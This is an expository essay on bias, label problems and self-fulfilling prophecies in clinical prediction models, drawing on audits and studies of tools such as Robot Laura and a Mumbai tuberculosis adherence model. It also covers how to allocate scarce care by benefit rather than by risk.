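Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs to warn hospital staff when the patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2021. The developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil, including each patient's sex, age and outcome, and the system's prediction.

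The system was trained to predict death in hospital, and by design it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred (31% against 17% for men, and 26% against 12% for women). This kept the rate of missed deaths at 5% to 6% for both sexes, which is a defensible choice if staff have time to respond to the extra alarms.

Splitting the patients by age as well showed that, among those aged 18 to 39, the system's alarms were right for 68% of men but only 39% of women. Low precision alone could mean that few young women died, but the system also missed their deaths more often. The auditors divided each group's rate of missed deaths by a reference rate and considered ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 acceptable. The ratio was 1.43 for women aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 for those aged 40 to 59.

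Eticas recommended warning staff that the system underestimates risk in younger women and recalibrating it around the cut-off. The figures do not show whether the objective, the data or the vital signs themselves caused the problem, and they come from a single hospital, where probably few young women died. But an average for all women would have hidden the problem, and staff at the other hospitals had no way of knowing whether they had it too.

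### Is it only a data problem?

Many researchers attribute models' unequal treatment of groups to inequalities in the data, and this explains a good deal. Azhir and colleagues describe a 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after a short course of an antibiotic for acne. The hospital's warning system, trained mostly on lung failure caused by infection and injury, never issued an alert. If the training records contained no case like hers, changing the training objective would not have helped. Another system that Eticas audited, a child-welfare model in Latin America, scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month. Its developers had left that age group out of both training and testing, so its share in the formula above was zero.

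In an essay reprinted by Machine Learning Times (2021), Sara Hooker replied that models can amplify the biases in their data and that some designs amplify them less. Changing the design may also be easier than collecting comprehensive data. That argument is strong in low-resource settings. Wiens and colleagues needed several years to collect their Ugandan data, but a developer can train a second kind of model in an afternoon. The result from Ho Chi Minh City supports Hooker, because the difference came from the models' design when the data were the same.

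Model size is one such choice. Developers often shrink models to run offline on cheap phones. One way to do this is pruning, which removes the numbers in a model that contribute least. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2020 finding by Hooker and colleagues that pruning can widen the gap for under-represented groups, because a smaller model keeps what it has learned about the most common features. Suresh and Guttag also report a similar effect for a training method that protects privacy by limiting what a model can reveal about any one record. That method also reduces the influence of unusual records.

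Neither finding comes from a clinical model on a phone, so the size of the harm in that setting is unknown. Comparing each group's errors before and after shrinking the model would be an easy way to measure it. Many tools for poor clinics are small from the start. Smart Triage, for example, has only nine weights, so it needs no pruning but can capture few differences between groups.

A study from Pune, India, fits neither side of the argument well. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes models built to help general practitioners recognise lung disease from a questionnaire and a simple breathing test. The model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is often due to smoking, had an AUC of 0.94 for women and 0.89 for men, although the data included fewer women. Varying the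 share of women in the training set from 50% down to 12.5%, with 1,000 runs for each mix, hardly changed the gap.

Fletcher and colleagues think smoking explains why the men were harder to classify. About 55% of the men smoked and none of the women did, so the men were a more varied group. Richer patients, most of whom did not smoke, also got better predictions than poorer ones. If this is right, neither more records of the same kind nor a new objective would improve predictions for the men much, though more detailed questions about smoking might. With only 36 patients who had this disease alone, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

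### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which counts some patients' errors more heavily during training. In the urban and rural example, model B scores better once each rural patient counts more than 1.2 times as much as each urban patient.

The effect of extra weight depends on which patients receive it. Afrose and colleagues first gave more weight to every breast cancer patient who died, but this barely changed the results for Asian patients or for those in their forties. They then increased the weight only for deaths in the group they wanted to help, trying weights from 1 to 20. The share of deaths the model correctly predicted rose from 62% to 80% for Asian patients and from 58% to 76% for those in their forties.

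A lower cut-off would probably have achieved some of that gain, since a model penalised heavily for missed deaths will predict death more readily and so raise more false alarms. The researchers also used a closely related method, which copies the records of patients who died instead of reweighting them. In one comparison, it made results for patients under 30 worse overall because the model wrongly flagged more survivors. A clinic where one nurse has to answer every alarm may not be able to handle the extra false alarms that come with the improvement.

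Another option is to train a separate model for each group, but each model needs enough data from its group. When Afrose and colleagues trained a model on Black patients alone, it did worse than the general model on almost every measure. They did better when they kept everyone's records and added copies of deaths from one group. In 16 of 24 comparisons across four prediction tasks, the model enriched this way for a group caught more of that group's deaths or other rare outcomes than the alternatives did. But for Hispanic and Asian patients in intensive care, the model enriched for Black patients did best, so matching by race is not a reliable rule. The small groups also had too few patients for the researchers to choose a separate cut-off for each group well.

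Separate models also require staff to record the group correctly and someone to maintain every version, and sometimes separate models are not allowed. In Pune, Fletcher and colleagues could not use different models for men and women, so they moved the single cut-off to the point where sensitivity and specificity were the same for both. The model was then right for about 89% of each sex, but women lost a little accuracy, and it is not clear that men gained any. Equality between groups is a poor goal if it is achieved by serving one of them worse.

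The most radical remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group and ignore the average. This would mean choosing model B, whose worst error rate is 15% rather than 30%. But it would also mean choosing, over model B, a model that was wrong for 14.9% of both groups, even though that model would make 149 errors per 1,000 patients in the original population instead of 78. If one group is harder to predict, as the men in Pune may have been, training can make predictions much worse for everyone else in exchange for very small gains in that group.

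Azhir and colleagues consider the worst-case approach potentially too conservative for clinics and propose a compromise:

minimise L_common + λ × L_rare, while performance for common cases stays above a set minimum

The number λ sets how much the rare cases count. They call the choice of λ political, and they want clinicians, patients' representatives, health economists and ethicists to make it together, as committees do for clinical guidelines. Anyone who wants λ near zero should have to justify it. The proposal is untested, and a district hospital is unlikely to have such a committee. A health ministry might, and it could set one value for many hospitals. The same reasoning applies when the groups are health facilities and some have hardly any records, as in the Sierra Leone work described later.

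### Which groups to check

All these remedies require someone to first decide which groups matter. The American studies divide patients by race, which often makes little sense elsewhere. *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023) points out that most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity instead, and that health surveys there do not usually record race. A model that works equally well for Black and white Americans may still fail some groups in Ghana or Kenya.

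They suggest considering many characteristics, including ethnicity, language, religion, skin tone, literacy, disability and whether a patient lives in a town or a village. Some of these are directly connected to the data. Hospitals with scanners are mostly in cities, so rural patients are missing from image collections. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin, and blood oxygen is one of the nine inputs to Smart Triage. Asiedu and colleagues single out learning bias as a reason to judge models by impact metrics as well as accuracy.

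The list comes from argument and existing literature rather than from tests of models, and it is too long to use in full. Africa has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and 2,000 languages. The Kenyan test of Smart Triage included 338 seriously ill children, so a group with a tenth of them would have about 34. If sensitivity in that group were 89%, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, and combining two characteristics would make the groups even smaller. Developers therefore have to choose a few groups in advance, preferably with local clinicians and patients. Whether patients live in a town or a village is a sensible characteristic to start with, because it affects both the care they can reach and the records they leave.

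Some characteristics are dangerous to record. Asiedu and colleagues include sexual orientation, but 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality, and a leaked dataset could put patients in prison. However, a model can still score groups differently when a characteristic is left out. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model deliberately excluded indigenous status, and indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the omission only made the difference impossible to monitor with the model's own variables. In their audit, they recommended recording indigenous status for evaluation but not using it for predictions.

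## Learning from records that past care has shaped

A model can predict equally well for every group of patients and still produce bad recommendations, because its labels record what happened to people under the care they received. If a nurse's visits kept a patient well, the records show only that the patient stayed well. A model trained on these records learns to rate such patients as low-risk, and staff who trust it may stop visiting them.

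In *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (2019), Killian, Shah and colleagues faced this problem in Mumbai, where they wanted to help health workers decide which tuberculosis patients to visit at home.

### Tuberculosis treatment by telephone

Tuberculosis treatment usually takes six months, and patients who miss doses are more likely to die, relapse or develop drug-resistant disease. To prevent missed doses, health workers traditionally watch patients swallow every dose, which means frequent trips to a clinic. Indian tuberculosis programmes use a system called 99DOTS, which replaces these trips with phone calls. The packaging hides a phone number behind each daily dose, and patients see the number when they take out the pills. They call it for free, and the system records the dose as taken. A day without a call counts as a missed dose.

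Health workers follow these records on a dashboard. A patient who has not called by the afternoon gets a text message, then a call from the health worker. After some days without a response, the patient may get a home visit. One worker may look after more than 100 patients, so home visits are scarce.

The Mumbai data covered 16,975 patients at 252 health centres between February 2017 and September 2018. Patients logged about 1.46 million doses by phone. Health workers entered another 710,000 by hand, for instance when a network failure had kept a patient from calling. But they rarely recorded their own texts, calls and visits.

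### A correct prediction and the wrong advice

Suppose a patient misses a week of doses. A health worker visits her, and she takes her pills every day of the following week. The data show seven missed doses followed by seven taken ones, but not the visit. A model trained on many records like hers learns that a good week tends to follow a bad one.

Suppose another patient then misses a week of doses. The model predicts that he will take his pills, and if the health worker visits him as usual, he probably will. A test on past records would count such predictions as correct. But the health worker is using the model to decide whom to visit, and a low predicted risk puts this patient at the bottom of the list. Without a visit, he may well keep missing doses. Killian and colleagues point out that using the model this way takes visits away from the patients who would benefit most.

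The model estimates how patients do when health workers behave as they did in the past. But a health worker deciding whether to visit a patient needs to know how the patient would do without a visit. Standard methods for estimating this need a record of who received a visit, and the Mumbai data did not have one.

### Keeping home visits out of the labels

Killian and colleagues used the dashboard to work out when visits were likely. Every day it gives each patient an attention level, which depends on the doses missed in the last seven days:

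- 0 or 1 missed: MEDIUM
- 2 or 3 missed: the same level as the day before
- 4 or more missed: HIGH

(In fewer than 1% of cases, a recent note by a health worker sets the level to MEDIUM instead.)

The researchers assumed that only patients at HIGH might receive a home visit. They then trained the model on patients at MEDIUM, using the past seven days to predict whether each patient would reach HIGH in the next seven.

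If the assumption holds, no visit during the predicted week can affect the label. A patient who stays at MEDIUM all week gets the label 0 and receives no visit. If she reaches HIGH on Thursday, she gets the label 1 that day, and any visit comes too late to change it. So a prediction that a patient will stay at MEDIUM is a prediction of what will happen without a visit. The task also suits the health workers, who can already see on the dashboard which patients are at HIGH and could use an earlier warning.

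The assumption is plausible but hard to check. It is based on conversations in Mumbai, where the researchers learned that health workers prioritize patients who are missing doses. National guidelines from 2005 required a home visit after a single missed dose, although later ones leave the visit to the worker's discretion. If some workers still followed the old rule, their visits did affect the labels.

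The rule also doesn't remove any lasting effect of earlier visits from the training data. Suppose a health worker visits a patient rated HIGH, who then takes six of her next seven doses. She returns to MEDIUM, and her records re-enter the training data. If the visit keeps her on track for another week, the model will underestimate the risk for similar patients who have had no visit.

Texts and phone calls also stay in the data, because workers can text and call almost everyone at little cost. The model therefore predicts risk given that workers keep texting and calling as before. A manager can use it to decide who should get extra calls, but using it to cut calls would repeat the original mistake.

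The influence of past care is harder to remove from the records when the prediction covers a longer period. Killian and colleagues also trained a model to predict the final treatment outcome from a patient's first 35 days. They could not apply their rule for removing this influence, because nearly every patient meets health workers in person several times over the following months. The model may help a city estimate how many extra staff it needs, but it cannot be used to identify which patients would be safe without care.

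### Results on past data

The screening left 16,015 two-week samples, and in 2,437 of them the patient moved to HIGH. The researchers trained a neural network called LEAP on the daily calls and 29 other features, such as how regular a patient's calling times were. They compared it with the measure health workers already had, the number of missed calls in the past week.

Because home visits are scarce, the study used a strict cut-off of three missed calls for the existing measure. It then set LEAP's cut-off to give the same false-positive rate on the test data, a random quarter of the samples.

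| | Missed calls | LEAP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients caught before reaching HIGH | 204 | 248 | 21.6% |
| Missed doses caught | 204 | 360 | 76.5% |

The second row counts the doses that patients missed between the warning and reaching HIGH. A patient who has missed three doses needs to miss only one more to reach HIGH, so the existing measure catches just one dose per patient. LEAP can give earlier warnings because it uses other signs of trouble, such as a patient skipping two days and then calling three times in one day to catch up.

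The test data should have included about 600 patients who reached HIGH, so LEAP still missed more than half of them at this cut-off. The extra 156 doses are also only opportunities to help. No health worker had yet acted on LEAP's warnings, and the results cannot show how many of the doses a visit would have saved, which depends on benefit as well as risk. Nor did this comparison measure how much harm the screening avoids, since both methods used the screened data. The case for screening rests on the argument about hidden visits, which is convincing without a number. (The team also trained a version of LEAP directly on the quality of a visiting plan, an experiment described later.)

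### Missed calls and missed doses

Even without hidden visits, the 99DOTS labels would be seriously flawed because they record phone calls rather than doses taken. Nearly 15% of the patients with a recorded outcome called on fewer than a quarter of days but still finished treatment successfully. On the dashboard these patients look like some of the most urgent cases, and LEAP would rate them as high-risk too. Even if a model predicted the labels perfectly, health workers who followed it would be sent to people who take their pills but don't call.

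This is label bias, because the recorded label differs from the quantity needed for care. The number of missed calls in the first week was almost useless for identifying these patients, but the number of doses that health workers entered by hand that week did nearly as well as LEAP. These patients also tended to come from particular treatment centres, so local habits may explain part of the problem.

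Because a patient can be treated successfully without taking every pill, Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*, checked more directly. They visited 597 patients unannounced and tested their urine for isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug. Of these, 310 came from clinics in Mumbai, and the other 287 had HIV and came from Chennai and Vellore. The tests showed that 88% had taken the drug recently, but only 66% had called to report a dose.

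Only 21% of the patients whom 99DOTS classed as not taking their medicine were in fact not taking it. In the Mumbai group the figure was 12%, so a health worker there would have to visit about eight such patients to find one who needed help.

The call records also missed some patients who did need help. Of those whose urine contained no drug, 39% had called recently to report a dose. The figure rose to 61% when Thomas and colleagues included doses entered by health workers. They suggest that patients do not like to admit missed doses to a health worker. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, a study of another Indian cohort, found a similar pattern. The AUC of 99DOTS against urine tests was 0.65 with patients' calls alone and 0.61 with health workers' entries added.

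In Uganda, adding health workers' entries raised the median share of doses recorded as taken from 58% to 99%, according to *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment*. A model trained on the full Ugandan records would have very few missed doses to learn from.

The urine test is also imperfect. It detects most doses from the previous two days, so a patient who takes pills every other day can pass. The researchers also could not enrol or find 22% of eligible patients, who may have been less careful with their treatment. Even so, 99DOTS records are a poor guide to who is taking their medicine. The screening rule cannot correct this, because the attention levels are themselves based on calls.

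### Cost as a measure of need

The best-known case of label bias comes from the United States. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm that chose patients with complex health needs for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, since sicker patients generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

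The algorithm's cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both races. Checking accuracy separately for each race could therefore have missed the problem, because cost, the label the algorithm predicted, understated one group's needs.

Diagnoses can mislead in the same way. If clinicians test one group at an earlier stage of disease than another, a model trained on diagnoses will give priority to the group tested earlier. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes estimating the risk each patient would have if clinicians tested everyone as they test the better-served group. This bias matters wherever poor or rural patients rarely reach a laboratory. A family that cannot afford the bus fare to a hospital will have no hospital costs, diagnoses or admissions on record, even if its children are very ill.

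### Risk under a stated course of care

A better label, such as the number of uncontrolled illnesses, would largely fix the American algorithm. No label could correct for the hidden visits in Mumbai, because nobody can record how a visited patient would have done without the visit.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this second problem target specification bias. It arises when decision makers want to know what would happen under a particular course of care, but the labels record what happened under the care patients actually got. Tal reserves "label bias" for labels that misrepresent real events, such as a wrong test result, but in the broader sense both problems are label bias.

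Tal's main example dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But when another program learned readable rules from the same data, one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The hospital had recorded the deaths correctly, and the doctors had acted sensibly.

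Some invented numbers show how this happens. For any group of patients,

recorded risk = share treated × risk with treatment + share untreated × risk without treatment

Suppose that, with ordinary care, 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of those without asthma. Intensive care lowers the risk for patients with asthma to 5%, and 90% of them receive it. Their recorded risk is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If the other patients all get ordinary care, their recorded risk is 10%. A perfectly accurate model would rank patients with asthma as safer, although they need intensive care most.

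Tal points out that more data from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because its doctors would keep treating asthma the same way. Caruana's team found it only because they could read the rule and ask doctors about it.

The remedy is to state a course of care and estimate the risk under it. Tal suggests imagining that all patients receive the same care, but this leaves open which care that is. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, choose the risk without the intervention, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to intervene. One way to estimate it is to train the model only on patients who did not receive the intervention. This works under two conditions:

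- The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of patients and their outcomes. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, and the records do not show how patients looked, the untreated ones will be healthier than they seem on paper.
- Every kind of patient must sometimes go without the intervention. If a hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, its records cannot show how they would do elsewhere.

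The screening rule in Mumbai is a version of this method for data that do not show who received the intervention.

Past care can distort a model's test scores as well as its training. If a model flags the patients whom an intervention helped most, many of them will have avoided the bad outcome and will count as false alarms. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show that this can give the worse of two models the higher measured AUC. Researchers who have run a randomised trial of the intervention can get an unbiased AUC from the control group, who did not receive it.

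Records also go out of date when care changes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that a model trained on pooled records is unreliable if those records cover a pilot programme that later ends or expands. For example, if a donor stops paying for home visits, the model will keep predicting the results patients had when they received the visits.

Developers who ask a language model to write their code can easily miss all this. Zhang and Coston asked 11 such models to write code that predicts patients' future health costs, so that a health system could choose whom to enrol in a support programme. The code needed to allow for the programme's effect on patients already enrolled. None of 180 responses from older models did so, and only 3 of 150 from models available in September 2026 did. Another 60 of those 150 mentioned the problem but did not fix it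 in the code.

When the request explained in plain language how the programme affected costs and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models were right 99% of the time and the older ones 57%. Fewer than 1% of patients in that dataset had joined the programme, so the mistake would probably have changed most predictions very little. In a tuberculosis programme where staff visit many patients, the same mistake could matter much more.

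### When a harmful model looks accurate

In the Mumbai and pneumonia examples, patients whom the model rated as safe would do badly without the usual care, so its accuracy would fall and someone monitoring it might notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can instead become more accurate.

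In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with terminal cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

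The mathematical result covers a simple situation in which staff treat either everyone or no one before the model is introduced. The model divides patients into two groups, and staff treat only one of them, while the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model harmful if either group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

In a hypothetical example, a treatment lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among 100 high-risk patients and from 30% to 20% among 100 low-risk patients.

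| Treated before | Treated after | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk only | 90 → 70 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Everyone | High-risk only | 60 → 70 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| No one | Low-risk only | 90 → 80 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Everyone | Low-risk only | 60 → 80 | 0.62 → 0.71 |

In the last row, the high-risk group accounts for 40 of the 60 deaths before the change and 60 of the 80 after it. The model now better separates patients who die from those who survive, because 20 more high-risk patients have died. In the first row, the treatment saves 20 high-risk patients, and the model looks little better than chance. A manager who judged the model by AUC might withdraw it.

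When a treatment helps both high-risk and low-risk patients, AUC falls if staff give it to the high-risk group and rises if they give it to the low-risk group. In either case, patients gain if the model led staff to introduce the treatment and lose if it led them to withdraw it. The model's accuracy on past records affects neither the change in AUC nor the effect on patients.

Calibration is more informative, but a loss of calibration doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. In the last row, a model that was well calibrated beforehand predicts a 40% death rate in the high-risk group, and 60% die, so the change was harmful. In the first row, it predicts 60% and 40% die, so the change was beneficial. Calibration fails in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple situation, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not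 changed patients' outcomes.

The table is only a rough guide, because real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one and most models use more than one yes-or-no feature. But the harmful cases can occur with ordinary treatments. In simulations, they appeared even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The risk is greatest where staff reserve a scarce treatment for patients with the best prospects, as they may with ventilators in a pandemic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had a stem-cell transplant. Even if the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will never show the improvement,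 because none of them receive ECMO.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that predictions of poor survival that lead clinicians to withhold treatment hinder learning even when they do not change the outcome. The record shows a low predicted chance of survival, no treatment, and death, whether the patient would have died anyway or would have been saved by the treatment.

Models already in use are shaping the records that developers will use to train later models. A tuberculosis model from the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI has flagged nearly 35,000 of more than 147,000 patients as high-risk at the start of treatment, leading to over 22,000 interventions. If that extra care works, future records will show these patients doing better than they would have without it. A new model trained on those records could rate similar patients as low-risk, unless staff have recorded who received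 the extra care.

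## Risk, benefit and scarce capacity

A model can correctly estimate the risk each patient would face without a home visit and still lead staff to visit the wrong patients, because the patients at highest risk are not always the ones a visit would help most. Some are so ill that a visit would come too late. Others are at risk for a reason that a visit cannot change, such as an infection that resists the available drugs.

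### Ten home visits

For each patient,

benefit = risk without the visit − risk with the visit

If staff can make at most K visits, the allocation problem is to choose a set S of patients so as to

maximise Σ bᵢ over the patients i in S, where S has at most K members

Here bᵢ is the benefit to patient i, and the sum is the number of bad outcomes the programme can expect to avert. If every visit takes the same effort and visiting one patient does not affect the others, the solution is to visit patients in descending order of benefit until the visits run out or the benefit falls to zero. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) gives the same rule for scarce goods in general. This rule covers a single round of choices. When patients' needs change from week to week, the problem becomes a restless bandit, which the next section covers.

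In an invented example, staff can make ten visits, and each of two groups has at least ten patients.

| | Risk without a visit | Risk with a visit | Benefit | Bad outcomes averted by ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 2 |

Staff avert half a bad outcome on average if they rank patients by risk and make all ten visits in group A, but two if they rank by benefit and visit group B instead. A perfect risk model would not change this, because it would still rank group A first. If the model were so inaccurate that half the visits went to each group by chance, the visits would avert 1.25 bad outcomes, more than twice as many as with perfect risk predictions.

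### When ranking by risk works

Suppose instead that a visit removed a third of every patient's risk. The benefit would then be 20 points in group A and 10 in group B, and ranking by risk would be right, as it is whenever benefit rises with risk. A patient with twice another's risk benefits more as long as the share of risk the visit removes is more than half the share it removes for the other patient. In the first example, the visit removed a twelfth of the risk in group A and two-thirds in group B.

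*A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* gives two examples of treatments whose benefit depends on the patient's risk. An invasive heart procedure improves survival after a heart attack in high-risk patients but not in low-risk ones. A lifestyle programme for people close to developing diabetes helped those at high risk much more than those at lower risk.

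Blood pressure treatment may follow the other pattern. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. Intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the usual sign of high risk, and by 9.36 points among people with a predicted benefit above zero. But neither rule selects a fixed number of people, so the comparison does not show how much a clinic with limited capacity would gain by choosing patients by predicted benefit. The trial's original analysis had found no significant differences in benefit between demographic groups.

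Inoue also reports on an experiment in Oregon in which public health insurance had no significant effect on blood pressure overall. A later analysis found that blood pressure did improve in a subgroup of people with little or no previous spending on health care. An algorithm that ranks people by predicted cost, like the American one described earlier, would probably put them near the bottom.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rankings in practice. The study covered 9,266 low-income patients in Washington State who were in the top 30% by predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. A company called Waymark offered them help with medicines, appointments and social problems. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of predicted risk, while the other switched to contacting them in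 order of predicted benefit. The outreach staff did not know which method had produced their lists.

Over the next four months, the switch was associated with 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month. This is encouraging, but the clinics were not chosen at random, and some of the researchers worked for Waymark, which earns its money from such reductions. Only 31% of patients took up the help, and among them the reduction was 208 per 1,000. If the whole effect came through those patients, the overall reduction should be about 64 per 1,000, not 92. The gap could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, or the clinics may have differed in some other way.

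### A triage simulation

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) extends the allocation problem to several resources, each with its own capacity, and tests it on a simulated emergency department with 500 patients, 50 places for diagnostic imaging and 30 monitored beds. The risk model's AUC is fixed at 0.85. One policy gives places to patients whose risk exceeds a cut-off until the places run out. Another gives them to the patients with the greatest benefit, defined as the reduction in their risk of deterioration multiplied by the severity of their condition.

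Over 100 runs, the benefit-based policy achieved 18% to 25% more total utility than the risk cut-off, and 45% to 60% more than choosing at random. Its relative advantage grew as places became scarcer. Since the AUC never changed, the difference came entirely from how each policy used the predictions.

The patients are synthetic, and the benefit-based policy is scored on the quantity it optimises, so it was almost certain to score higher. The simulation also supplies each patient's risk reduction, which a real hospital would have to estimate, so the result does not account for errors in that estimate. The result illustrates that two policies with the same AUC can do different amounts of good. The figure of 18% to 25% depends on how Ferzana set up the simulation and does not indicate how much a hospital would gain.

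### Why benefit is harder to estimate

A programme can often learn risk from records it already has, if it accounts for the effects of past care. Benefit is the difference between two outcomes, and each patient experiences only one of them, so estimating it reliably usually takes a large randomised trial. Researchers would need about 370 patients to measure the 60% risk in group A to within 5 percentage points. They would need about 1,500, half of them visited and half not, to measure the 5-point benefit with the same margin of error, and they still could not be sure that the visits helped at all.

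Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials to compare ranking people by risk with ranking them by predicted benefit. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, though the estimates were very uncertain. Ranking by risk therefore looked somewhat better than choosing at random. Ranking by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the class-size trial. In the others, the data were too few or too crude to predict who would benefit.

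Sharma and Wilder then added some information about how each person had actually fared to the benefit-based ranking, to imitate a much better model. The ranking now did better in all five trials, and usually still did when they biased the data. They conclude that the main obstacle is predicting benefit well. That seems right, but the size of the advantage is open to the same objection as Ferzana's, because a ranking based partly on the outcomes will look better than any ranking a programme could use.

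A programme can choose which groups to treat without measuring every benefit precisely. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) studies a planner who must pick the K groups, out of M, that would benefit most, where a group might be a clinic or an age band. A rough estimate is enough to place a group on the correct side of the cut-off when its benefit is far above or below it. A mistake near the cut-off loses little benefit, because the groups on either side benefit almost equally.

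They prove that, unless too many groups fall near the cut-off, the number of patients needed to get within a fraction ε of the best possible total benefit grows in proportion to M/ε, where M is the number of groups. Measuring each group's benefit to within ε takes a number proportional to M/ε². For 50 clinics and an ε of 10%, M/ε is 500 and M/ε² is 5,000. In data from five real trials, even fewer patients than M/ε were enough, although the researchers had to treat the full trials' estimates as the truth.

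For the home visits, a trial with 100 patients in each group would measure the benefit in group A only to within about 19 points either way, which is too imprecise to be useful as an estimate. But it would rank the two groups correctly about 88% of the time. Such a ranking helps a ministry choosing between districts more than a nurse choosing between patients, because the method treats everyone in a group alike. The method also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, even if rough, and estimates from records shaped by past care are often biased.

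### Learning while treating those in need

Randomised trials are rare in social programmes partly because staff do not want to turn away people who seem to need help most. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2025) propose a lottery in which people in greater need have a higher chance of a place, but nobody's chance is 0% or 100%. Because these chances are known, the programme can correct for them afterwards and get an unbiased estimate of the average benefit.

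The cost is that the estimate needs more people. If outcomes vary equally with and without help, the number needed is roughly proportional to the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

where p is a person's chance of getting a place. An ordinary trial with even odds gives 4. If the half of patients at higher risk have an 80% chance and the rest have 20%, the result is 6.25, so the programme needs about 1.6 times as many patients, but 80% of the places go to the higher-risk half. At 99% and 1%, it would need about 25 times as many.

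Wilder and Welle tested optimised versions of such lotteries on data from the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A lottery could often keep 90% of the value of strict targeting by need while requiring less than twice the sample of an ordinary trial. This seems well suited to a programme that must already turn people down for lack of places. The lottery would also leave records of who received help and why, which the Mumbai tuberculosis data lacked. Its main limit is that it measures only the average benefit. That can show whether home visits are worth paying for, but finding out who benefits most takes more data.

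### Do the worst-off come first?

So far the aim has been to avert as many bad outcomes as possible. Many people think instead that the worst off should be helped first, even if they gain less. Wilder and Welle don't take a side, and their method works with either view.

One way to express the claim is to give each patient a weight wᵢ and maximise Σ wᵢbᵢ. Visiting group A first is then right only if preventing a bad outcome there counts more than four times as much as preventing one in group B. If the bad outcome is death, this weighting is hard to defend by risk alone, since a patient from group B who dies loses as much as one from group A. It is easier to defend if group A's patients are also poorer or have had worse care all their lives.

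Such weights can reverse a decision, but they may have to be large. In the trials Sharma and Wilder studied where benefit-based ranking worked at all, risk-based ranking usually became preferable only if the planner gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of a person at the 25th. They point out that their method values help only by its effect on people's outcomes. Someone who thinks that need creates a duty to help, whatever the result, would not accept the calculation.

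The best evidence on the size of the conflict comes from a cash programme in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data on 4,749 such households to predict how poor each would be without the money and how much each would gain from receiving it. They then compared the most deprived half with the half that gained most.

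The two halves overlapped only partly. Without the money, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most. But the money raised household consumption 64% more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. Larger households tended to be better off and better able to use the money, perhaps because they had more working-age adults.

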